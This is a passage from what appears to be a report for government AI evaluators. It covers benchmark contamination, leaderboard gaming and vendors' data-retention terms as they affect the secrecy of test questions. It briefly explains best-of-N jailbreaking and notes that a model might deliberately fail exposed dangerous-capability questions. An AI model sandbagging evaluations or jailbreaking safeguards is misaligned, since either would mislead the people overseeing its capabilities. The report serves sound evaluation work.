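The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. The model had improved on the kind of prompt that Arena users write, but not in general knowledge. The result shows the weak point in the inflation formula, because data from the same source as the test was enough to raise the score.

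The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than the ones governments test and may respond differently to the same data. The researchers did not tune the training, and they believe companies with more Arena data could gain more. They say companies probably do exploit this data, but they do not show that any company did. They also disclose a stake in the outcome, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard.

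LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions graded by an AI judge, without human votes, so a gain there does not prove a gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes, though that correlation might be weaker for a model fine-tuned on Arena data. But a government's test is also a fixed set, often graded automatically, so in this respect ArenaHard resembles it more closely than the live site does.

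The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains by testing many versions and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and report about 100 points for ten versions in a summary, but about 50 for twenty in the main text. LMArena replies that such numbers depend on a spread the researchers chose, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. When Cohere entered one model twice under different names, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena points out that the margins of error overlap, which suggests ordinary noise, though a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from that noise.

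According to LMArena, this advantage shrinks to zero as new users vote on the published model. A government test lacks that correction if the office reuses its questions.

Arena also differs from a government test because it deliberately shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers, to help improve those models. The study therefore shows how useful test prompts can be to a company that is free to use them, but it is weaker evidence about a vendor that has promised a government not to use them.

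### What contamination studies add

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The problem is old, and researchers first had to look for it in closed models from outside. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe an early method in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before.

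In a more recent case described in the same essay, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, in February 2026 after an audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. The test and the software behind it were public, so nobody needed API logs to obtain them. The audit also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found faults in 59.4% of them. A low score can therefore result from faulty questions, which is one reason for an evaluator to let outsiders check old questions.

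Newer work suggests that contamination is getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a sharp rise within a single month and finds leaked questions even in base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a test example to see whether it would produce the rest. They then rescored the models, giving no credit for examples detected this way.

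This "Anti-Hack" score is deliberately harsh because it gives no credit for the detected questions but keeps them in the total. In the example with 400 questions, a model with a true rate of 40% would score 80 out of 400, or 20%. Removing the 200 exposed questions would give 80 out of 200, which matches the true rate of 40%. The method also requires access to a base model that continues plain text, and a government evaluator with an ordinary API account may have access only to the finished chat model.

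Contamination seems to inflate scores more when more data has leaked and when the model is larger, according to 2026 research cited in *Double Blind Evals* (2026). If this holds for Arena-style data, a large model might gain more from it than the small model that Singh and colleagues tested.

None of these studies reports a vendor exploiting a government evaluator's questions. They examine public tests and a public leaderboard, where researchers can compare many models and publish their results. A government office with a secret test might not notice a vendor exploiting it, and might not announce it if it noticed. The worry is therefore based on vendors' ability and incentive to exploit the questions.

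The risk remains when a contractor runs the tests. Scale AI's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, that lets the government write the benchmarks while independent companies run them. If the contractor uses the vendor's API, the vendor still receives the questions. Developers may also choose whether to share their results with the institute, so a developer could test several versions and share only the best score, much as it could on the Arena.

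### When the vendor should see a failure

A vendor that sees its model fail can also fix it, which is often what the evaluator wants. If a model gives usable help with a weapon, the public is safer once the vendor knows, and that matters more than losing a few test questions.

Sometimes a model scores badly because of how the test was run. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the way the test used the API. The test had left off two settings, one that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and one that condenses long conversations to fit the model's length limit. An evaluator who had hidden everything from OpenAI might have continued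 to underrate the model.

ARC Prize now reports results under two labelled conditions, one with the same minimal harness for every model and one with tools that the vendor designed for managing long tasks. It also publishes replays of how models played, which vendors can study without asking for the hidden tasks. A defence office could similarly write twenty practice questions in the style of its test and give them to every vendor before the test begins.

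When a vendor learns that its model failed a question, it may repair the underlying fault or only the answer to that question. The office can tell which by testing the next version on related questions the vendor has not seen. For example, before reporting that a model forgets to allow for unloading ships, the office should write several questions about unloading trains, trucks and aircraft, and withhold them from the vendor. If the next version handles those as well, the office has good reason to believe that the fault was repaired. The office can also report the fault in general terms without disclosing the question, although the vendor will then need longer to reproduce the fault.

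### How keepers of private benchmarks limit exposure

ARC Prize, a private organization that tests commercial models, divides its tasks into public ones, "semi-private" ones that it sends to vendors through their APIs, and private ones for its own competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report, lists 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test. It warns that the semi-private tasks carry some risk of leakage because ARC Prize has sent them through commercial APIs.

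ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every company whose model it tests, but it still expects that some tasks may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and watches whether scores on the semi-private tasks move suspiciously close to those on the public ones. It does not give models web search, because a search could send a task to other sites. It also tells vendors that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated tests of slightly improved models.

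When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with compulsory 30-day retention of prompts and answers, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic began to let enterprise customers keep this data on their own servers in November 2026, which may remove the objection. Unlike a non-profit that can wait for better terms, a safety institute that has to assess a dangerous model before release may have to test on the terms it can get.

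In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, said that a developer's models normally qualify for its leaderboards only the first time that developer encounters a set of prompts. This rule does not depend on what vendors promise about data retention. Scale AI may make an exception for a major launch, but it then shows the model in grey with a warning that the developer could have seen the prompts in API logs.

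The rule protects the first score very well but excludes most later ones. Readers can compare the models that different developers had at the time, but they cannot track one developer's progress on the same questions, which a government office needs to do if it wants to know whether this year's model is better than last year's. Scale AI said it would refresh its prompts and leaderboards several times a year, which is expensive when experts write every question.

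FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was exposed more directly. OpenAI paid for the first 300 problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* includes a statement from Epoch AI that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

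Withholding the solutions helps protect a test run through an API, because the vendor cannot train on answers it does not have. But a model that can already solve a problem can produce the answer itself, so withholding solutions works best for problems that are still too hard for any model. It also does not stop the vendor from choosing training data that matches the subjects of the questions.

Epoch AI shows full records of FrontierMath answers only for public problems, and it blocks bots from the records of its other tests to keep those records out of training data. But when problems are secret, fewer people can find mistakes in them. A June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. The collection now has 338 problems, of which Epoch AI has published twelve. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the collection.

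### Splitting, retiring and replacing questions

A government evaluator can borrow from all of these policies. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes two common ways to keep test data out of training, hiding it and regularly replacing it, and warns that testing through an API can expose a hidden set. An evaluator who has to use an API will therefore probably need to do some of both.

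The simplest step is to hold some questions back. The office might send 200 of its 400 questions to this year's models, reserve 100 for next year's and never send the last 100 to any vendor. It should choose them at random within each subject, but keep questions that share a scenario together, because seeing one reveals much of what is in the others. Once the reserved questions are in use, a statistical comparison with the old ones may also show whether anyone exploited the exposure.

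Splitting the question set makes each result less precise. For a model with a true rate of 40%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4.8 points with 400 questions, 6.8 with 200 and 9.6 with 100. Running the same questions five times averages out the variation in a model's answers to each question, but it doesn't make up for the lost precision because it doesn't test any new situations. An office that expects its candidates to differ by only five points will need to write more questions before it can hold many back.

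The team should send the most sensitive questions last, and only once. By then it will have found the bugs in its harness, so it will not have to resend the questions because a script crashed. If the questions cause the vendor to suspend the account, the team will already have its other results. It should also test all the competing models within a few days, so that no vendor has time to react to one round before the next. The team cannot tell from a single run how much a model's answers to these questions vary, but it could estimate that by repeating similar, less sensitive questions.

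The office can keep using exposed questions for a while if little depends on the result. For decisions about buying or releasing a model, it should retire a question once a vendor has had the chance to use it in building a new model. It can still run retired questions on models whose weights it holds, and it can publish the harmless ones so that others can look for mistakes. Before publishing them, it should check them as a group, because the classification problem described earlier remains after a test ends.

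Retiring exposed questions makes it harder to compare one year's results with the next. Examiners usually connect two versions of an exam by repeating some questions in both, but here vendors have already seen the repeated questions. The office can instead connect the versions by running both on an open-weight model that it keeps on its own machines and never updates. If that model scores 50% on the old set and 45% on the new one, the new set is probably about five points harder. The adjustment is rough, since the same questions might be easier for another model.

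It is safer to run several such models and, where the vendor still offers them, last year's commercial ones too. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 head-to-head comparisons between four models while the mix of tasks changed. When they removed one model halfway through, the final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed in. An office that changes its questions while old models disappear from the market could misjudge its candidates in the same way.

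Varying an existing question takes less work than writing a new one. For example, a question might ask how much diesel 40 trucks need for a 250-kilometre journey if each burns 30 litres per 100 kilometres. The answer is 3,000 litres. A program can change the numbers for each test and calculate the new answer, so memorizing an old answer doesn't help. But a model trained on a thousand versions of the question will still do well, though it may fail if the journey includes a ferry. Variants should therefore sometimes change what the model has to work out. These changes may alter the difficulty, which the office can check on its local models first.

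Some tests can draw on a steady supply of new material. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes private test sets that researchers build from each new six-month batch of scientific papers. A program turns passages from the papers into tasks in which a model must put fragments in order, fill gaps or predict what follows. Because the procedure stays the same, the sets are easier to compare than ones that people write afresh, although the papers may become harder or easier to follow. A defence office could build tests from new editions of unclassified supply manuals in the same way, but a model's success at filling gaps in a manual would be weak evidence that it could plan a convoy.

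Whatever mixture it chooses, the office should record when it sent each question to which vendor, and for which model. This record puts an upper limit on e in the formula. Suppose a new model scores 65% and its vendor has previously received a quarter of the questions. At worst, the model got all of those questions right because of exposure, so q is 1 and the true rate is (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 53%. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the worst case is that the model failed every exposed question on purpose. A score of 30% could then mean a true rate of 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%. These limits don't account for chance, and they fail if training on the exposed quarter also changed the model's performance on the rest. If the office would make the same decision at either end of the range of possible true rates, it can keep using the set. Otherwise, it needs new questions before it decides.

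## What retention terms promise and what they exempt

Most ways of exploiting a test question require the vendor to keep it, if only for a few days. The vendor's retention terms set how long it may do so. Large vendors publish these terms mainly in technical documentation, which is long, and the details that matter most to a test team are often in a note beneath a table.

### How to read a retention clause

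By default, OpenAI deletes abuse-monitoring logs within 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary" to prevent harm to its services or to someone else.

The team should first check which data the rule covers. This one covers abuse-monitoring logs but not application state, such as uploaded files, which has its own retention periods. The team also needs to know which endpoints, the addresses for different kinds of request, a rule applies to, because a privacy setting that covers text requests may not cover uploaded files. Rules can also vary by model, and vendors often apply stricter ones to their most capable models, which governments usually most want to test.

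This exception has no time limit, and OpenAI decides what is reasonably necessary. OpenAI could therefore truthfully tell an evaluator that it keeps their questions for 30 days and still have some of them on its servers a year later.

Finally, the team should find out who can change the term and how the customer would hear about a change. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, asked on Microsoft's support forum about a sentence that limited the storage of prompts to 30 days. The sentence was on Microsoft's privacy page in September 2024 but was gone by February 2025. Microsoft's change log for the page has two entries from the months between, but the removal isn't listed in either. A team should save a dated copy of every page it relies on and ask the vendor to put the important sentences in the contract.

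### OpenAI's settings and the endpoints they miss

The ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring settings both keep customer content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log, but they handle application state differently. To use either one, a customer needs OpenAI's approval and must accept extra requirements and take responsibility for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI's Responses endpoint, which handles text requests, stores response data for at least 30 days unless the request turns storage off. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) turns storage off automatically, even if the request asks for it, but Modified Abuse Monitoring does not. If a team has Modified Abuse Monitoring and leaves its harness on the default settings, its 2,000 answers will stay out of the abuse monitoring log, but OpenAI will still store them elsewhere. The team can prevent this by adding one line to the harness that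 turns storage off.

An administrator can also switch ZDR off for a single project while the rest of the organization keeps it, so the team should check that ZDR is on for the project whose key the harness uses.

The next table shows how OpenAI treated the endpoints that a tester is most likely to use, as of late November 2026.

| Endpoint | Use in a test | Abuse log by default | Application state | Eligible for ZDR |
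|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Single text requests | 30 days | At least 30 days unless storage is off | Yes |
| Chat Completions | Single text requests | 30 days | None, with short exceptions | Yes |
| Evals | Running and grading a test on OpenAI's servers | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Batches | Sending all the questions as one job | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Files | Uploading documents or question sets | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
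| Fine-tuning | Training a version of the model on the tester's examples | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Agents | Running an agent on OpenAI's servers | 30 days | Until deleted | No |

Customers with ZDR can still use the ineligible endpoints, but OpenAI stores the data those features need. If a tester loads the 400 questions into OpenAI's own evaluation tool, ZDR no longer covers those questions, and the tester probably sees no warning. The exemption also matters for fine-tuning, because safety testers may train a model on harmful examples to see whether its safeguards survive, and those examples could be the most dangerous text in the test.

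Both settings still keep text out of the abuse log on these endpoints, and the team can delete the stored copies when it has finished. But objects from OpenAI's older Assistants feature stay on its servers for 30 days after the customer deletes them, and indefinitely if nobody does.

Even the endpoints eligible for zero data retention store some data briefly. The encrypted cache of keys and values can last up to 24 hours. Background mode, which lets a program collect a slow answer later, writes the response to disk for about ten minutes, and OpenAI keeps audio answers for an hour so that a conversation can continue. These exceptions probably matter little for a test about fuel supplies, but a team that has promised its superiors zero retention should know about them.

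Under a term called Safety Retention, OpenAI may also make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It may then keep anything the customer sends to that model that its classifiers flag as a potential policy breach, even if nobody has established one, and its staff may read it. Content that the classifiers do not flag stays under the old setting. A separate term, Private Retention, lets OpenAI keep encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it.

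When OpenAI renewed its commitment to ZDR in August 2026, the only exception it noted was for images flagged as possible child abuse material. This is compatible with Safety Retention, since a customer under Safety Retention no longer has ZDR for the model concerned. But an official who read only the announcement would not know that human review could return.

OpenAI must notify the customer in writing and in advance, so an evaluator can stop sending questions as soon as the notice arrives. However, the published terms set no minimum notice period. If a contractor holds the account, the notice goes to the contractor, so the government office should require the contractor to forward it the same day and pause the test.

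### What Anthropic's ordinary zero retention leaves out

Anthropic now calls its ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement "Legacy ZDR", to distinguish it from the newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which uses storage the customer controls. Anthropic enables Legacy ZDR separately for each organization, so if an agency opens a new account for a sensitive project, that account starts without ZDR even if the agency's main account has it.

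Anthropic's list of features ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) resembles OpenAI's. It includes batch jobs, uploaded files, agents that Anthropic hosts, and code execution on its servers, where data from the code's container can remain for up to 30 days. ZDR also excludes the Console, the website where customers manage their accounts and try out prompts. If an engineer pastes a failed question into the Console to see what went wrong, ZDR doesn't cover that copy.

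A software update can have the same effect. Versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools from February 2026 onwards filter their results by running code, which makes them ineligible for ZDR unless the developer turns the filtering off. A harness that complied in January could have stopped complying after someone upgraded a tool, with no error message.

Anthropic warns customers with zero data retention (ZDR) not to rely on the API to block features that ZDR doesn't cover. The API does block most of these features for customers who handle patient records under American health privacy law, and returns an error that names the feature. An evaluator could ask for the same blocking, or set its own harness to allow only the features it has checked.

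The exception for flagged content is the most important one for safety testers. Anthropic may keep prompts and answers for up to two years, instead of the ordinary 30 days, if its automated trust and safety systems flag a chat or session. This applies whatever arrangement the customer has. Anthropic released three generations of its Fable model between June and November 2026, so it could build several new models while it still held a flagged question.

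Anthropic describes the trigger differently for its API and its coding tool, Claude Code. For the API, a flag from an automated system is enough. For Claude Code, Anthropic refers to sessions flagged "for a policy violation". The difference could matter to an evaluator whose questions about ransomware set off a classifier although the test breaks no rule. Before testing, the evaluator should ask whether Anthropic deletes flagged text once a reviewer decides the flag was a false alarm. It should also ask what counts as a session, because an agent may take dozens of harmless steps before one sets off a classifier, and Anthropic might keep them all.

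OpenAI's terms are better for evaluators on this point. OpenAI has to write to a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer before it starts keeping flagged text, whereas Anthropic's exception lets it keep flagged text from the first request without notice.

### The Covered Models rule and its changes in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its first two Covered Models. Most customers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their data. Organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to accept retention or stay with other Claude models. The rule applies on every platform that offers the models, including those of cloud hosts.

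The list has grown with each release. As of early December 2026, Anthropic had designated six models.

| Date of designation | Models | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | All commercial customers |
| | Mythos 5 | Approved partners |
| 31 August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | All commercial customers |
| | Mythos 5.1 | Approved partners |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | All commercial customers |
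| | Mythos 5.2 | Approved partners |

Anthropic describes its retention period differently in two places. In its list of Covered Models, it gives 30 days as a minimum, after which it deletes the data automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. In its description of data practices, it says only that it keeps the data for 30 days. An evaluator who needs a firm deletion deadline should ask for the words "no more than 30 days" in its contract.

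A customer with ZDR can confine the 30-day rule to one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR in the others. A team that also tests older Claude models needs a separate workspace to keep ZDR for those tests, since the rule covers everything sent from the workspace with retention. If the team sends the same questions to both models, Anthropic will have the questions from the Fable test, and ZDR in the other workspace will protect only the older model's answers.

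The rule annoyed customers who handle sensitive information. On 2 September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from the rule after businesses complained. The headline overstated the change, because 30-day retention remained the default for both models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new safeguards were ready. Anthropic later extended the offer to Fable 5.2.

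### Does a government evaluation qualify?

Anthropic offers this temporary option to eligible customers "for their own internal business applications". It contacts some organizations directly, and others can apply through a form. How well "internal business applications" describes a government evaluation depends on who is testing and why.

A ministry that wants to give Claude to its own staff has the best case, because its test is part of preparing an internal application and the phrase doesn't exclude public bodies. Anthropic also names the public sector among the customers it consulted about the new safeguards. A safety institute fits less well, since it may have no plan to use the model for its own work and may publish its findings for others. It could reply that testing models is its work and that its harness is an internal application. That is a fair reading, but Anthropic may not have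 intended it. The word "own" is also a problem for a contractor that runs tests for a government client.

Anthropic decides who is eligible, so an evaluator needs a written answer that names the evaluation, the account and the models. Even after agreeing, Anthropic may modify or withdraw the option, including in response to misuse, and it does not promise notice. The two-year exception for flagged content presumably also applies, because Anthropic attaches it to ZDR arrangements generally.

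The option also omits Mythos, which may be the model a safety institute most needs to examine. According to Anthropic, Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for biology and cyberattacks. An institute that wants to know what the model could do without those safeguards has to test Mythos. Another exception lets Anthropic expressly authorize ZDR for any Covered Model, and it probably suits such a test better. An institute already negotiating for access to Mythos can ask for this authorization at the same time.

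### Google's terms depend on the contract

Google sells its Gemini models through the Gemini Developer API and Google Cloud, where it also hosts other companies' models. The retention period depends on the service, the model and the type of contract. The table combines the usage policy and zero-data-retention terms for the Developer API with the abuse-monitoring rules for Google Cloud.

| Service and model | What Google keeps for abuse monitoring | Who can avoid it |
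|---|---|---|
| Gemini through the Developer API | Prompts, context and answers, for 55 days | Projects that Google approves for ZDR |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement, by default |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google Cloud | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, in the customer's own cloud environment | Nobody by default, but a Master Agreement rules out human review |
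| Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Approved projects, if the vendor offers ZDR for the model |

A government that buys through a Master Agreement gets much better terms for most Gemini models than an office that signs up online with a credit card. The team should find out which contract covers its account before it sends anything, because a small test project may have started on the online terms even if the ministry has a Master Agreement.

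An evaluator cannot tell from the term ZDR alone whether a vendor logs content. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may keep prompts and answers for 30 days. It still considers this consistent with ZDR standards for Master Agreement customers, because the logs stay in the customer's environment and Google's staff cannot review them. That may well be a good arrangement for an evaluator, but it differs from OpenAI's promise to keep no log of the content at all.

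Approval for ZDR on one service does not apply to another either. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that a customer with ZDR on OpenAI's own API needs separate approval from OpenAI to have it for OpenAI's models on Google Cloud. Turning off storage in each request does not provide ZDR there. Without approval, Google stores the prompts and answers in the United States, which a European or Asian ministry might not expect.

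Some features store data regardless of the contract. If a model on Google Cloud uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps the search queries derived from prompts for up to three days, and customers cannot turn this off. If the model uses Google Maps, Google keeps the prompts and answers for 30 days. Google also caches Gemini inputs and outputs in memory for up to 24 hours by default, and for some models it writes derived data to disk when memory is full. Customers can disable the disk cache or all caching.

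For Covered Models, Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google's cloud, but Google says that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing of the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's automated tools analyse the logs where Google keeps them. An evaluator should ask each company whether any text leaves Google's environment and whether Anthropic's staff can read it.

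### Microsoft keeps samples for human review

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, among others, as "Azure Direct Models" in its Foundry service. Microsoft does not make prompts or answers available to OpenAI, so for these models the evaluator's concern is what Microsoft keeps. For Claude in Foundry, however, Anthropic processes prompts and answers under its own terms.

When Microsoft's automated system finds signs of recurring abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample without storing the text, but Microsoft stores text that it needs for human review. Authorized employees can then retrieve individual requests, with a manager's approval each time. Microsoft doesn't state in its current privacy terms how many days it keeps this text, so an evaluator should ask.

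Approved customers can get modified abuse monitoring, which ends the storage and the human review. Microsoft says only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, and some advanced models may have stricter criteria. Automated review may continue. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access and ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further restrictions. A team halfway through an evaluation with a fixed deadline may not feel free to refuse, though in theory it can.

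The terms for pre-release tests need a separate check, because a government that receives early access to a model could easily be using a preview service, with weaker privacy terms than it has for finished products. Microsoft's terms for previews of its generative AI services allow it to store inputs and outputs for abuse monitoring, and allow staff to review flagged data unless the terms for that preview rule this out.

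### Why vendors want to keep the traffic

The vendors' main argument is that some attacks are invisible in a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

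1 − 0.99^N

With 300 attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. A classifier that checks each prompt separately may find nothing alarming in the three or so that work, because they work by looking harmless. Someone who can compare all 300 will notice the pattern at once.

Other attacks spread a harmful task over several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and later ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an administrator protecting a network, but together they may point to an attack. Anthropic makes the same argument about state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns.

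Anthropic seems to believe its own argument. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that customers would dislike the 30-day rule and that the rule could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". A company has little reason to choose such a rule unless it sees a danger. OpenAI accepts the danger too, but disagrees that the vendor must hold readable logs. Its Private Safety Processing system is meant to find patterns across requests without showing the text to staff. Anthropic's new safeguards move toward the same approach, so the two companies now disagree more about who should store requests in the meantime than about whether to compare them.

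The argument for storing test questions is weaker when the customer is a government evaluator than when it is unknown. The vendor knows who the evaluator is and usually why it is sending dangerous questions, so storing them teaches the vendor little about real attackers. But a thief could steal the evaluator's key, and an account with relaxed safeguards would be an attractive target. The vendor can reduce this risk without storing the questions. OpenAI, for example, accepts API requests for its specialized GPT-6 Cyber model only from internet addresses on an approved list. A test office with fixed addresses could offer to accept the same restriction in return for better retention terms.

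### Why safety tests trigger the exceptions

Safety tests resemble the attacks that these systems are meant to detect. An evaluator measuring how well a model resists jailbreaking may run a best-of-N attack. Precautions that protect a test can also look suspicious. A program that changes the numbers in each question to prevent memorization produces hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. OpenAI wants to detect repeated probing of safeguards and threats disguised as routine research. An automated system may have difficulty distinguishing such disguised threats from actual research.

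Asking a question repeatedly makes the vendor more likely to keep it. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of requests at random. If the team asks each of its 400 questions once, the vendor would keep about 20 of them on average. If it asks each question five times, the chance that at least one copy is flagged is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and the vendor would keep about 90. Real flags are less random, because a question that sets off a classifier once will often do so again, so the true number probably lies between 20 and 90. In a test about weapons, where a classifier might flag half the requests, the vendor could keep most of the questions even under a zero data retention agreement.

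The flagged questions are also the ones the evaluator most wants to keep secret. A vendor would learn little from retaining 20 random questions about fuel and ammunition, but the questions a classifier selects are more likely to show which attack methods a security agency knows about and which it considers serious.

Evaluators often ask vendors to relax safeguards so that refusals do not spoil the results, but this can bring more logging, and a team that also wants less storage has to negotiate for that separately. OpenAI's Daybreak programme reduces refusals for approved security work, but approval does not include zero data retention (ZDR). A project that already has ZDR can use GPT-6 Cyber only after it sets up Private Safety Processing. Google Cloud does not apply the strict logging rules to ordinary use of recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models, but it does once a customer enables them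 for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved customers access for security work.

The team also has to describe its purpose accurately. The legal terms in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian edition of the application form for trusted cyber access, restrict government users to defensive work that supports an approved government mission. They permit authorized security testing and exclude offensive operations. A safety institute testing whether a model can break into a practice network should be able to qualify, but a defence office considering the model for real attacks should not, and applying would disclose its plans to OpenAI. OpenAI can suspend access or add requirements at its sole discretion, so the team should finish its most important tests early.

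Unless the vendor tells the team which requests its classifiers flagged, the team has to make a cautious guess from its own records about what the vendor still holds. A classifier probably flagged any question that the model refused or that led to a warning or a change of model. If the vendor is Anthropic, the team should treat these questions as exposed for two years after the test, even on an account with ZDR, and leave them out of any later test of Anthropic's models that will decide a purchase or a release.

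## Where to run the model and who keeps the logs

An evaluator who can't accept a vendor's retention terms can sometimes run the same model somewhere else. What the vendor sees depends mainly on who operates the machines, because the operator chooses the software that reads each request and decides where the logs go. The table starts with the arrangement that usually lets the vendor see the most.

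| Arrangement | Who can read content | Who holds any logs | Who sees metadata | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own API | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | Secrecy, but little else |
| A commercial cloud host | The host, and for some models the vendor | Usually the host | The host, and the vendor in part | Unreleased versions and some features |
| A dedicated instance | Whoever operates it | Whoever operates it | Whoever operates it | Money, and some choice of models |
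| A government or classified cloud | Approved staff of the host, and sometimes of the vendor | The host or the agency | The host and the agency | Speed, and often the newest models |
| Weights run by the evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator | Most closed models |

The order is only approximate. A dedicated instance that the vendor runs, for example, shows the vendor more than an ordinary cloud host does.

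A safety institute often has to use the vendor's own API, because no cloud host sells unreleased models. A defence office that wants to buy a finished product has more options.

### What changes when a cloud host runs the model

A cloud host runs its own copy of the model, using weights the vendor supplies under a contract. The host does not pass customers' requests to the vendor unless the two companies have agreed that it will. Amazon Web Services (AWS) handled every model on Bedrock this way until June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

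A product's name doesn't always show who runs the model. An official who approves "Claude on AWS" could be approving Bedrock or a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock, retained data stays with AWS, but on Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles it, as it does for its own API.

Different hosts also keep different logs for the same vendor's models. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google Cloud stores all prompts and answers for several OpenAI models unless it has approved the project for zero data retention (ZDR). A team that can choose its host should compare these rules before comparing prices.

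Using a host does not always hide the customer from the vendor. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS and the model's vendor consider requests for zero data retention (ZDR) on restricted models one account at a time, so the vendor probably learns who is asking. If a customer's traffic looks abusive, AWS may also email to ask what the customer is doing, and can suspend the account if nobody replies. The test office should make sure somebody reads that mailbox and knows how to answer without describing the test questions.

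The company that hosts a model may also compete with its developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models, so an office that compares Claude with Gemini on Google Cloud gives its test questions to Gemini's developer.

### How Bedrock's retention modes work

Customers choose how much data retention to allow on Bedrock. It offered three main modes in June 2026 (none, default and provider_data_share), and AWS has since added a fourth.

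| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | AWS stores no prompts or answers |
| default | AWS follows the model's own policy and may store content, but does not give it to the vendor |
| aws_review | AWS may store content and its staff may review it, if the model requires this |
| provider_data_share | AWS may also share content with the vendor, though it no longer does so |

Each model has a list of allowed modes. Bedrock ranks the modes from none, the strictest, to provider_data_share, the most permissive. It accepts a request only if the customer's mode is at least as permissive as the model requires. Claude Fable 5 requires at least aws_review, so if the team has chosen none or default, one of Bedrock's two endpoints lists the model as unavailable and the other returns an error.

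Choosing a mode that permits retention doesn't make AWS store all traffic. Claude Opus 4.8 allows the mode `none`, so AWS does not retain its traffic for review even if the customer has chosen `aws_review` for Fable 5.

The customer can choose a mode for a whole account or for a single project. Bedrock uses the project's mode if there is one, then the account's, then the model's default. An office could set its account to "none" and permit review only in the project that tests Fable 5. But anyone who can edit a project can loosen its setting. AWS provides a sample access policy that prevents this by rejecting every mode except "none".

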